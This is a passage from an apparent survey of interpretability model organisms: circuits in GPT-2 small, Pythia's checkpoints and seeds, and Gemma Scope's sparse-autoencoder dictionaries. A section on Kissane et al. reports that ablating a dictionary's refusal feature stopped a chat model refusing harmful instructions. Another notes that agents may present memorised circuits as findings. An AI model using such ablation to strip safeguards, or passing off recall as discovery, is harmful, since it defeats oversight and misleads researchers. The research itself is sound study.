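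*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a test of this kind with a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder. This tool is related to the sparse autoencoder. It reads the input to an MLP and uses a limited number of active features to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire trained one on GPT-2 small, with 589,824 features over the 12 layers. The team chose the greater-than task because its well-studied circuit relies on MLPs, which transcoders are meant to analyse.

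Researchers picked out the most influential features on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then varied the start year and measured how each feature changed the score of every possible ending, as Hanna and colleagues had done for neurons. Many features favoured later years, but the one that contributed most to the answer "18" mostly favoured endings above 60 whatever the start year, so it promoted 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another worked only when the start year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and one fairly influential feature wrongly favoured small numbers.

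Goodfire concluded that the results validate the method and suggest that it may break computations down differently. The evidence for validation is limited. The team counted the matches as evidence for the method, but could not tell whether the mismatches were discoveries or errors, because Hanna and colleagues had not established exactly how the MLPs make the comparison. Goodfire also acknowledges that selecting features from one prompt may have included irrelevant ones.

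GPT-2 small was still in use in October 2026, seven years after its release. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They used four circuits that people had found by hand in trained language models, three in GPT-2 small (IOI, greater-than and acronym prediction) and one in a four-layer model without MLPs.

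They began by swapping some of each circuit's components for others to make many circuits of equal size. They scored each one on 100 prompts by how closely its predictions matched the full model's, and on 100 other prompts by how often it gave the right kind of answer, which was a later year for greater-than and the same answer as the full model for the other tasks. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the one that does better on the first score does worse on the second.

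When the researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the score misranked 6.1% of the IOI pairs and 4.4% of the greater-than pairs. When they used zeros instead, it misranked 53.4% of the greater-than pairs. They then ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method produced. The score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of these pairs, depending on the method.

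Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations, which disturb the rest of the circuit. Restoring some of the model's original signals corrected 96 of the 100 clear misrankings they chose. Ordinary replacement usually did little practical damage, though, since the worse circuit in a misranked pair was behind by only about one or two percentage points on average. The benchmark for "better" is also behavioural, and a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

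This study relies less on the known circuits as the correct answer. Geng and colleagues used them to set the size of the circuits and as starting points, but also measured their performance alongside the others. On greater-than, two of the automatic methods produced circuits that did as well as the hand-made one on average. The small model was useful because the study ran 360 searches (three tasks, four methods and 30 repeats), each limited to 30 minutes. But the results on trained language models come from GPT-2 small and an even smaller model, so they are evidence of a problem with the score, not an estimate of how common it is in larger models.

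Some researchers now evaluate AI agents by asking them to carry out interpretability studies, and the IOI circuit is a poor test here too because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists individual heads, referring to published values and TransformerLens tutorials. GPT-5 wrongly credits the study to Anthropic. It also says the S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers. An agent that names the right heads may therefore be remembering them from published work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *The Story is Not the Science* about agents they asked to replicate established papers.

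### What GPT-2 small is too weak to show

Hanna and colleagues wanted to study mathematical ability, but GPT-2 small has very little of it, so they designed a task simple enough for the model to do. They then had to leave out years such as 1700, which the tokenizer encodes as one token instead of two. The model failed on similar problems. Given the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17", for example, it repeated 32. The paper explains in detail how GPT-2 small compares the two-digit endings of years, but it reveals little about how models that can do arithmetic do it.

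The IOI prompts are similarly narrow, with fixed templates and one-token answers. The acronym task asks for three letters, but Geng and colleagues score each letter separately and give the model the correct earlier ones, so the task amounts to three one-token completions. Most of what people know about circuits in GPT-2 small concerns how it predicts the next word of a sentence that a researcher designed.

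Many behaviours are missing from GPT-2 small. OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and it can't reliably work through a problem in several steps. Researchers therefore can't use it to study how a chatbot refuses a harmful request, or whether a model's written reasoning matches what it computes.

Researchers can sometimes get around a weak model by measuring something other than its answers. Hatua tested GPT-2 small on negation, sarcasm and other uses of context that change the sentiment of a sentence. He trained a classifier to read the sentiment from the model's final layer instead of asking the model for a judgement, then patched earlier layers to see what changed the classifier's output. The effects of context were strongest in the first few layers or the last one, and never peaked in the middle layers, where earlier work on BERT had led him to expect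 them. This is a reason to be wary of carrying conclusions over from BERT. But the classifier shows what can be read from the activations, which may differ from what GPT-2 small would use to predict its next word.

The way OpenAI trained the model may also have affected the findings. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads exist because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a larger model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, as many later language models are. Dropout may still make backups more common in GPT-2 small, but it can't be the only cause, and backups aren't peculiar to GPT-2.

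Wang and colleagues defended their narrow focus by comparing GPT-2 small to the model organisms of biology, where work on one species often leads to discoveries about others. They expected the phenomena they described to appear more widely. Their evidence was a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, where a small number of heads again wrote directly to the output, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

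## Pythia

Researchers adopted BERT and GPT-2 small after companies had built them for other purposes. Pythia is unusual because its developers designed it to be studied. EleutherAI publishes its models along with the code and data behind them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained the models because they found no existing set that had public training data, many copies saved during training, and the same design at every size.

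### The suite

The 2023 release had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI also offers two smaller ones, with 14 and 31 million.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Attention heads | Seeds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 × 8 | 48 | 10 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 × 12 | 144 | 10 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 × 16 | 384 | 10 |
| Pythia 1.0B | 16 × 8 | 128 | 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 384 | 1 |
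| Pythia 2.8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 × 40 | 1,440 | 1 |

Pythia 1.0B has fewer attention heads than Pythia 160M, despite being larger. Pythia 160M is the closest match to GPT-2 small, with the same number of layers and heads. It has more parameters mainly because it uses separate matrices for embedding input tokens and scoring the next token, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

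Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same text in the same order, using the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training began, one at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. None of the other model suites they compared had more than 30. They also released a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at any training step, and trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

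Pythia's developers cared more about keeping the design constant across sizes than about getting the best performance from each model. For example, they ran attention and the MLP in parallel at every size, although other developers had reported that this hurts models below 6 billion parameters. They expected the small models to perform worse as a result, but these did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

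### Ten seeds of the same model

With only one training run per size, a researcher can't tell which of a model's properties are accidents of its random starting point. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of the five smallest models, from 14M to 410M parameters, nine more times, which added 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. They stopped at 410M because larger models would have cost too much.

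In these runs the seed determines both the initial parameters and how the software shuffles documents and packs them into batches. Runs with different seeds therefore use the same dataset in a different order, and if the resulting models differ, we can't tell whether the initial parameters or the data order was responsible.

Models of the same size trained from different seeds mostly reached similar accuracy, but they often gave different answers. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, their agreement settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. For two models that spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means agreeing on 62.5% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. An explanation of why one model got a particular question right may therefore not apply to a model trained from another seed, even if both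 have the same overall score.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations at many checkpoints to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The probes' scores rose along nearly the same path at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. This shows that the information became readable at similar points in training, but not that the models used it.

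In two of the ten 410M runs, training loss spiked and final accuracy was well below that of the others. A researcher who had only one of those two runs might have mistaken its weaknesses for a property of all 410M models. Statistics of the parameters, such as their average size, became abnormal long before accuracy dropped. But these statistics could be used to predict final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

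### Questions that need the training history

Checkpoints and a known data order allow experiments that nobody can run on a finished model alone. To test whether the pronouns in the training text affect a model's gender bias, Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end (the last 7% of training), using the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Nothing else changed, so they could attribute any difference to the pronouns, which they could not have done by comparing models trained on different datasets. At all four sizes they tried, the retrained model relied less on stereotypes about occupations, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one.

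They also tested whether models memorise text they see late in training better than text they see early, as several of the researchers had expected. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were spread evenly through training. In another experiment they counted how often the terms in a question had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. After about 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions about more frequent terms, while smaller models mostly showed no such link.

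These experiments measure behaviour, but the same resources let interpretability researchers find out when a mechanism forms and whether it lasts. GPT-2 small is little help for this because OpenAI released only the finished model and kept the training data private.

### Circuits across sizes and checkpoints

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied how Pythia models perform four tasks over the course of training. The first two were IOI and greater-than. In the third, the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he", and in the fourth it should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". They picked these tasks because even small models can do them and because earlier studies of other models suggested how those models do them. They measured performance in models up to 12B, but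 searched for circuits only up to 2.8B because of the compute required.

Patching connections one at a time at every checkpoint would have been too slow, so Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates from gradients how much each connection matters. This method takes the same number of runs whatever the model's size, but is less accurate than patching. They then looked for the smallest set of high-ranking connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

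Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same amount of text. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning, and on IOI the 6.9B and 12B models learned more slowly than the mid-sized models. The relevant heads also appeared at similar times. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the models began to succeed at IOI.

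The heads that did each job changed during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model also had a successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Late in training, that head lost this role and a head in another layer took it on. Performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

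To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the finished 160M model. It had much the same stages as in GPT-2 small, from induction heads to S-inhibition heads to name mover heads. For each stage they then calculated

share = effect of disabling heads of the known types ÷ effect of disabling all heads that could influence that stage

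They measured these shares at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in the 160M model, and at about a third of those checkpoints in larger models up to 2.8B. The shares stayed fairly level and were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly change the scores of the names. So the procedure in the 160M model stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed, and the 2.8B model, about 17 times larger, used a similar procedure.

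Still, half of the influence at that stage comes from heads that fit none of the known types. The measure also starts from a procedure that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, so it works well for testing whether Pythia uses that procedure but poorly for discovering what else Pythia does.

Pythia 160M did not use duplicate token heads, but the larger models did. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task, and was based on at most six model sizes. Tigges and colleagues think that more heads take on the same role in larger models, rather than each head becoming more specialised. The components of circuits changed less during training in larger models, but those of the pronoun circuit changed a good deal even late in training.

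Negative name mover heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, but similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong name. Both names already have high scores before these heads act, and they lower the score of the name that appears more often in the prompt.

### Five ways for two mechanisms to be the same

If a model can carry out the same algorithm with different heads, it isn't obvious what a researcher should compare between two models. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, works on this problem in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. In a plain-language account of that work, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, he imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia 14M link adjectives to their nouns. The researcher has no reason to expect the same two heads to do this in a copy trained from another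 seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Any form of the finding that carries over to other models must be broader than a claim about those two heads.

Trott proposes five respects, or axes, in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job, so disabling either one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
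- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the model.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous token head.
- **Configurational:** their weights are similar, or occupy a similar region among all possible weights.

He borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical and researchers match cells by features such as their genes, connections and firing patterns. He considers only the functional axis necessary. The other axes give more reason to think that two mechanisms are alike, and they let researchers say exactly how two models differ.

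In all the Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B that Tigges and colleagues analysed, name mover heads do the same job, they form at similar times, and S-inhibition heads steer them. That is good evidence that these heads match in function, development and relation to other heads. But a claim about one particular head can fail even within a single model, as it did for head 6 in layer 4.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

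Trott tested his approach on 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and are among the simplest mechanisms in a transformer. The previous token heads in the IOI circuit are the same kind of head. He expected even very small models to have them, since knowing the last word helps predict the next one. If different seeds of the same model didn't agree on something this simple, they would be unlikely to agree on more complicated mechanisms.

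He took four sizes of Pythia (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) and the nine added seeds of each, which makes 36 models. For each one he examined 16 checkpoints, including all of those up to step 1,000 and only a few after that. He ran the models on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and gave every head a score:

R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. If a sentence has four tokens, and the head gives 90%, 60% and 30% of its attention to the previous token at the second, third and fourth, its score is 0.6. Trott averaged the scores over sentences and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

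The score began to rise at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. He fitted a single curve to all the models, predicting the score from the logarithm of the training step alone, and it accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). The curve puts the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. A high R² is fairly easy to get here because the score starts low and ends high in every model, so any curve that jumps at about the right time will fit most of the points. Still, the fit would have been much worse if some seeds had formed these heads ten times later than others.

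He also correlated the curves of each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes. In larger models the heads tended to appear slightly earlier, develop faster, and reach a higher peak score. Pairs of larger models also resembled each other more than pairs of smaller ones did. This fits the idea that bigger models trained on more data converge on similar solutions, but even the largest of the four sizes, 410M, is small, so the results provide little evidence about models at the scale of commercial systems.

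Position was much less consistent. In Pythia 14M, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and heads in later layers gave less attention to the previous token on average. Trott concludes that the timing of 1-back heads is systematic but their location is not.

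He notes that his experiment measures what the heads attend to, not what they do. A head can attend to the previous token and write output that no later component uses. In GPT-2 small, for example, name mover heads and negative name mover heads attend to the same name but have opposite effects on its score. To show that 1-back heads do the same job in all 36 models, someone would have to disable them and compare the effects. The experiment therefore supports a developmental match and tests the positional one, but does not test whether the heads match in function.

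Variation in individual heads between seeds also matters in practice. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that researchers who find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease shouldn't treat the circuit as a definitive account of the disease until they have found it in copies trained from other random seeds.

### What agreement within Pythia leaves open

Every Pythia model has the same architecture, apart from its dimensions, and was trained on the same text, so differences between sizes are easy to interpret. But a mechanism that appears in every size and seed may be common to language models in general, or it may result from how EleutherAI built the suite. Trott acknowledges this limitation, as do Tigges and colleagues, who point out that few other developers have released comparable suites. To find out whether a mechanism is general, researchers have to test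 another family of models, as some have done with Qwen2.5.

Pythia's timing results can't show whether a 1-back head needs a certain amount of text, a certain number of updates, or a high enough learning rate. Every model uses the same batch size, so 1,000 steps always means 2 billion tokens. The developers also gradually increased the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, over roughly the first 2,000 steps. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text calls for them. If they are right, a model trained on a different mixture of text could learn the same skills at other times. The token count has some outside support from a 2022 study, cited by van der Wal and colleagues, in which induction heads in other models formed at about 2.5 billion tokens.

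Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in ways that could affect circuits. The most obvious is the parallel layout. Leaving out the rescaling steps, a layer turns the activations h into new ones as follows:

GPT-2: m = h + attention(h), then new h = m + MLP(m)

Pythia: new h = h + attention(h) + MLP(h)

In GPT-2, the MLP reads what the heads in its own layer have just written. In Pythia it can't, so a computation in which an MLP uses a head's output needs at least two layers, compared with one in GPT-2. GPT-2 also adds a code for each token's position to the activations at the start, while Pythia builds position into each head's comparison of queries and keys. This could matter for IOI, since the circuit in GPT-2 small relies heavily on the position of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues found S-inhibition heads in Pythia that pass on a positional signal, though the two models may encode it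 differently.

Researchers often assume that such differences are harmless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), for instance, describes the GPT-2 architecture, notes that the Pythia models in its experiments use parallel attention, and states that this should not strongly affect the results. That may well be true for that study, but it is an untested expectation.

Pythia sometimes behaves differently from other models, but the available comparisons don't show why. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports experiments that modify a trained model's layers, for example by running them in a different order. Mistral 7B responded much like Llama 2 7B, which has a similar architecture, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. The parallel layout is one possible cause, but Pythia also had different training data, and the experiments weren't designed to separate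 their effects.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with Pythia 160M, its closest match in the suite. In GPT-2 small, it traces number comparison mainly to two attention heads. In Pythia 160M, it finds five heads and an MLP component in the last two layers, which also helps with subject-verb agreement. The paper calls this the largest qualitative difference between the two models. But Hanna and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small relies on seven heads and four MLPs for greater-than. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how the newer method selects components, and the rest could come from differences in the models' layout, position codes or training text.

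Training on the Pile also limits what researchers can study. Biderman and colleagues considered training on many languages but decided against it, partly because they didn't feel able to judge the quality of the multilingual datasets, so Pythia is poorly suited to studying how a model shares concepts between languages. Models below 1 billion parameters did badly on simple arithmetic and trivia, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, and the extra seeds exist only for models of 410M parameters or fewer. Researchers can therefore check a mechanism across ten seeds only for behaviours that these small models can perform.

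The missing experiment is to retrain a small Pythia model with one design choice changed, such as the layout, and see whether its circuits change. EleutherAI's public code and data make this possible, and the 45 extra runs show that a research group can train models of this size repeatedly.

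## Gemma 2 and its released dictionaries

In the summer of 2024, Google released Gemma 2, a general-purpose family of open-weight models with about 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma 2 lacks most of what makes Pythia useful for research. Google has not released its training checkpoints. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), the Gemma 2 technical report mentions web documents, code and science articles as training text but does not identify the sources.

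Gemma 2 became a default model largely because of Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that a Google DeepMind team trained on its activations and released the same summer as the model. Researchers could download, for free, millions of ready-made features covering every layer of two fairly modern models.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Before *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), sparse autoencoders trained on modern models had usually covered a single layer, and some of the largest dictionaries were for private models. To support circuit analysis, which needs features at every step of a computation, *Gemma Scope* covers three places in each layer of the two smaller models: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP.

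| Model | Layers in model | Places with dictionaries | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | All three places in every layer | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| | | Residual stream at layers 5, 12 and 19 | About 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | All three places in every layer | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| | | Residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | About 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | Residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131,072 |
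| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 42 | Residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The two smaller models have 68 layers between them, so dictionaries in two sizes at three places per layer come to 408. The main release also includes extra dictionaries at selected layers, and has more than 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of these features probably overlap, so the total is a poor measure of how many concepts the models represent. They also trained each dictionary at several levels of sparsity, which brings the number of files to over 2,000.

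All of these autoencoders use an activation function called JumpReLU. The encoder computes a score s for each feature, and each feature has its own learned threshold θ:

feature value = s if s is above θ, otherwise 0

If a feature's threshold is 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 and a score of 5 stays 5. In training, Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active features instead of their size:

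loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Because a count has no useful gradient, they used an approximate one, based on the scores that fall close to each threshold.

### What the dictionaries cost

To train a dictionary, someone has to run the model over a large amount of text and collect its activations. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers at each layer. At 4 bytes per number, the storage for one place in one layer is:

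1 billion tokens × 2,304 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 9.2 TB

Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. Storing the residual stream activations for 8 billion tokens takes about 74 terabytes for one layer and 1.9 petabytes for all 26. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations to disk and used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

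Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations rather than recomputing them for each autoencoder, because they trained many autoencoders on the same data with different sparsity settings. They estimated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than regenerating it once. But a training run on Gemma 2 9B then has to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to avoid waiting for data.

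The dictionaries are also large. A dictionary with 65,536 features for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has about 302 million parameters, because the encoder and the decoder each store 2,304 numbers per feature. An average layer of the model has about 78 million parameters.

Many research groups could afford to train a single dictionary. Some small studies use 400 million tokens, for which the activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B take up less than 4 TB. A researcher who needs one layer of a different model can often train a dictionary for it, but someone who wants to trace a computation through every layer will probably have to use a model whose dictionaries a large company has already paid for.

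### From a download to a default model

A released dictionary saves more work once other people have built software for using it. SAELens, a Python library, loads published dictionaries by name in a few lines of code. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one of the later dictionary sets, includes those lines, with a dictionary for GPT-2 small as the example.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a feature, see the texts that activate it most, and read an automatically written label for it. Its developers helped build the demonstration for Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia's page for the newer *Gemma-3-27B* lets visitors search the labels or jump to a random feature, so a researcher can look for a "deception" feature before writing any code.

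Benchmarks are another reason to choose Gemma 2. Researchers commonly run SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, on Gemma 2 2B, and the circuit benchmark MIB also includes that model. Anyone who trains a new type of autoencoder on the same model can compare it with published scores. The comparison is easiest at layer 12, where Gemma Scope has dictionaries in seven sizes, from 16,384 features to about a million. As a result, researchers can end up defaulting to the same layer as well as the same model.

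In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope for Gemma 3, the next family of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

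Even that budget didn't cover every tool for every model. The parameter count of a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Goodfire trained on GPT-2 small, grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, so anyone who wants a ready-made one from this release has to study a very small model.

The new dictionaries spread quickly. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team wrote that ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, would replace the 2024 dictionaries in its exercises with the new ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope 2 in the same subsection. Researchers may therefore leave Gemma 2 fairly soon, but many will probably move to Gemma 3.

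### What a user inherits from a dictionary

Anyone who downloads a dictionary also accepts its developers' choices of training text, size, sparsity and random seed. These choices limit which features the user can find, even if the model represents many more.

Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text like that used to train the first Gemma models, which was mostly English. Of the kinds of text they tested, reconstruction was worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and they suspect the English-heavy training text caused this. A researcher who finds few clear features for Finnish or Greek might therefore mistake a weakness of the dictionary for a weakness of Gemma 2.

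Larger dictionaries capture some features that smaller ones miss, and they also split broad features into narrower ones. For example, a single feature for famous buildings might become separate features for towers and temples. But a larger dictionary isn't always more complete, because it may use its extra capacity for common combinations of features it already had. Sparsity also limits what a dictionary captures. If only 15 features can be active at once, a minor aspect of a sentence may not be represented.

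The random seed also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. A feature's absence from one released dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for some of their dictionaries, so users can check whether a feature appears in more than one.

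### Refusal features and the choice of training text

The best-documented case of an inherited gap concerns refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) studies Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. Earlier work had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers can compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. A good dictionary should be able to express the direction with a few features.

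Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same layer. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They wrapped the Pile documents in Qwen's chat format, so the two datasets differed mainly in content.

The dictionary trained on conversations had a feature that was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile dictionary responded more broadly to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than one feature from the conversation dictionary. Kissane and colleagues removed each dictionary's best refusal feature from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation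 dictionary's feature was more effective at stopping refusals than removing the Pile dictionary's, and slightly more effective than removing the refusal direction itself.

They also trained dictionaries on the base model, which Alibaba later tuned for chat. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile text, so the training text mattered more than the model version in this experiment. Harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, and a dictionary with a limited number of features gains little by using one to represent them.

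These results most likely differ from those in Gemma Scope because the two teams measured different things. In Gemma Scope, dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version as dictionaries trained on the chat version itself. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much worse the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Refusal affects few tokens, so a dictionary can lack a refusal feature and still score well on average. Lieberum and colleagues also suggested that chat training adds some features with little effect on next-word prediction.

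It isn't clear how badly the problem affects Gemma 2. For the chat version of the 9B model, Lieberum and colleagues also wrapped ordinary documents in a chat format, the approach that failed on Qwen. But their dictionaries had up to four times as many features as the Qwen dictionaries and were trained on at least ten times as much text. Kissane and colleagues proposed running the same tests on Gemma 2 9B, and noted that their own results came from one small model, with a single autoencoder per dataset. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started from the base-model dictionaries and trained them further on real user prompts, some from LMSYS-Chat-1M, paired with Gemma 3's own responses.

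### Do the labels hold in other languages?

Most people first encounter a feature through its label, a short summary that a language model writes of the texts that activate the feature most. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a feature labelled with a concept still responds when the same content appears in another language. Karne chose Gemma-3-27B, Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia's labels because practitioners use them, so the study tested the default tools rather than language models in general.

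The test relied on Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one into the other exactly, so Karne could change the script of a sentence without changing its language, wording or meaning. The data were 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers checked.

Karne first compared the sets of features that were active at the last token of two texts:

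overlap = features active on both texts ÷ features active on either text

The overlap between two texts is the number of features they share divided by the number active in either. If each text activates 20 features and they share 11, the overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The same Serbian sentence written in two scripts had an overlap of 0.73. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning instead of spelling.

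This pattern held on Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the Llama model, Karne used Llama Scope, a separate collection of dictionaries. The overlaps there were lower, at 0.48 between the two Serbian scripts, but the comparisons ranked in a similar order. Because the Llama dictionaries also differ in size and training method, the lower numbers may have nothing to do with the model.

To test the labels, Karne took features that were active on both a sentence's English original and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of that sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases where the feature was inactive, at the deepest layer tested in each model, using labels written by Google's Gemini.

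| Model | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

On the 27B model, labels from Anthropic's Claude gave much the same pattern. The gap between the scripts was small or absent in early layers and grew with depth. Karne thinks features are less reliable on forms of text that were rarer in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four.

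The comparison between Serbian and English is harder to interpret than the one between the two Serbian scripts. Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian, so they were bound to do better in those languages, and Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Serbian played no part in the selection, which makes the difference between its two scripts more trustworthy.

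Karne also examined 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason the label left out. So some of the misses come from incomplete labels, and better coverage of Serbian would not fix them.

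The overlap result has therefore held in a different model family with a different dictionary, while the label failures have been shown only across sizes of Gemma 3. Karne acknowledges not testing labels on Llama. All three Gemma models also share a dictionary recipe and a labelling system, so the failures could come from the model, the dictionary or the labels.

Dictionary size is another possible cause. Karne used dictionaries with 16,384 features and only about 10 to 20 active at a time. DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 features with 30 to 60 active for most work of this kind. Karne repeated the overlap test with a larger dictionary and with a less sparse one, but did not repeat the label test.

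### Features as classifiers

If dictionary features correspond to meaningful concepts, they should make good classifiers. To detect toxic text, for example, a researcher could pick the few features that best separate toxic from harmless examples. The usual alternative is a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

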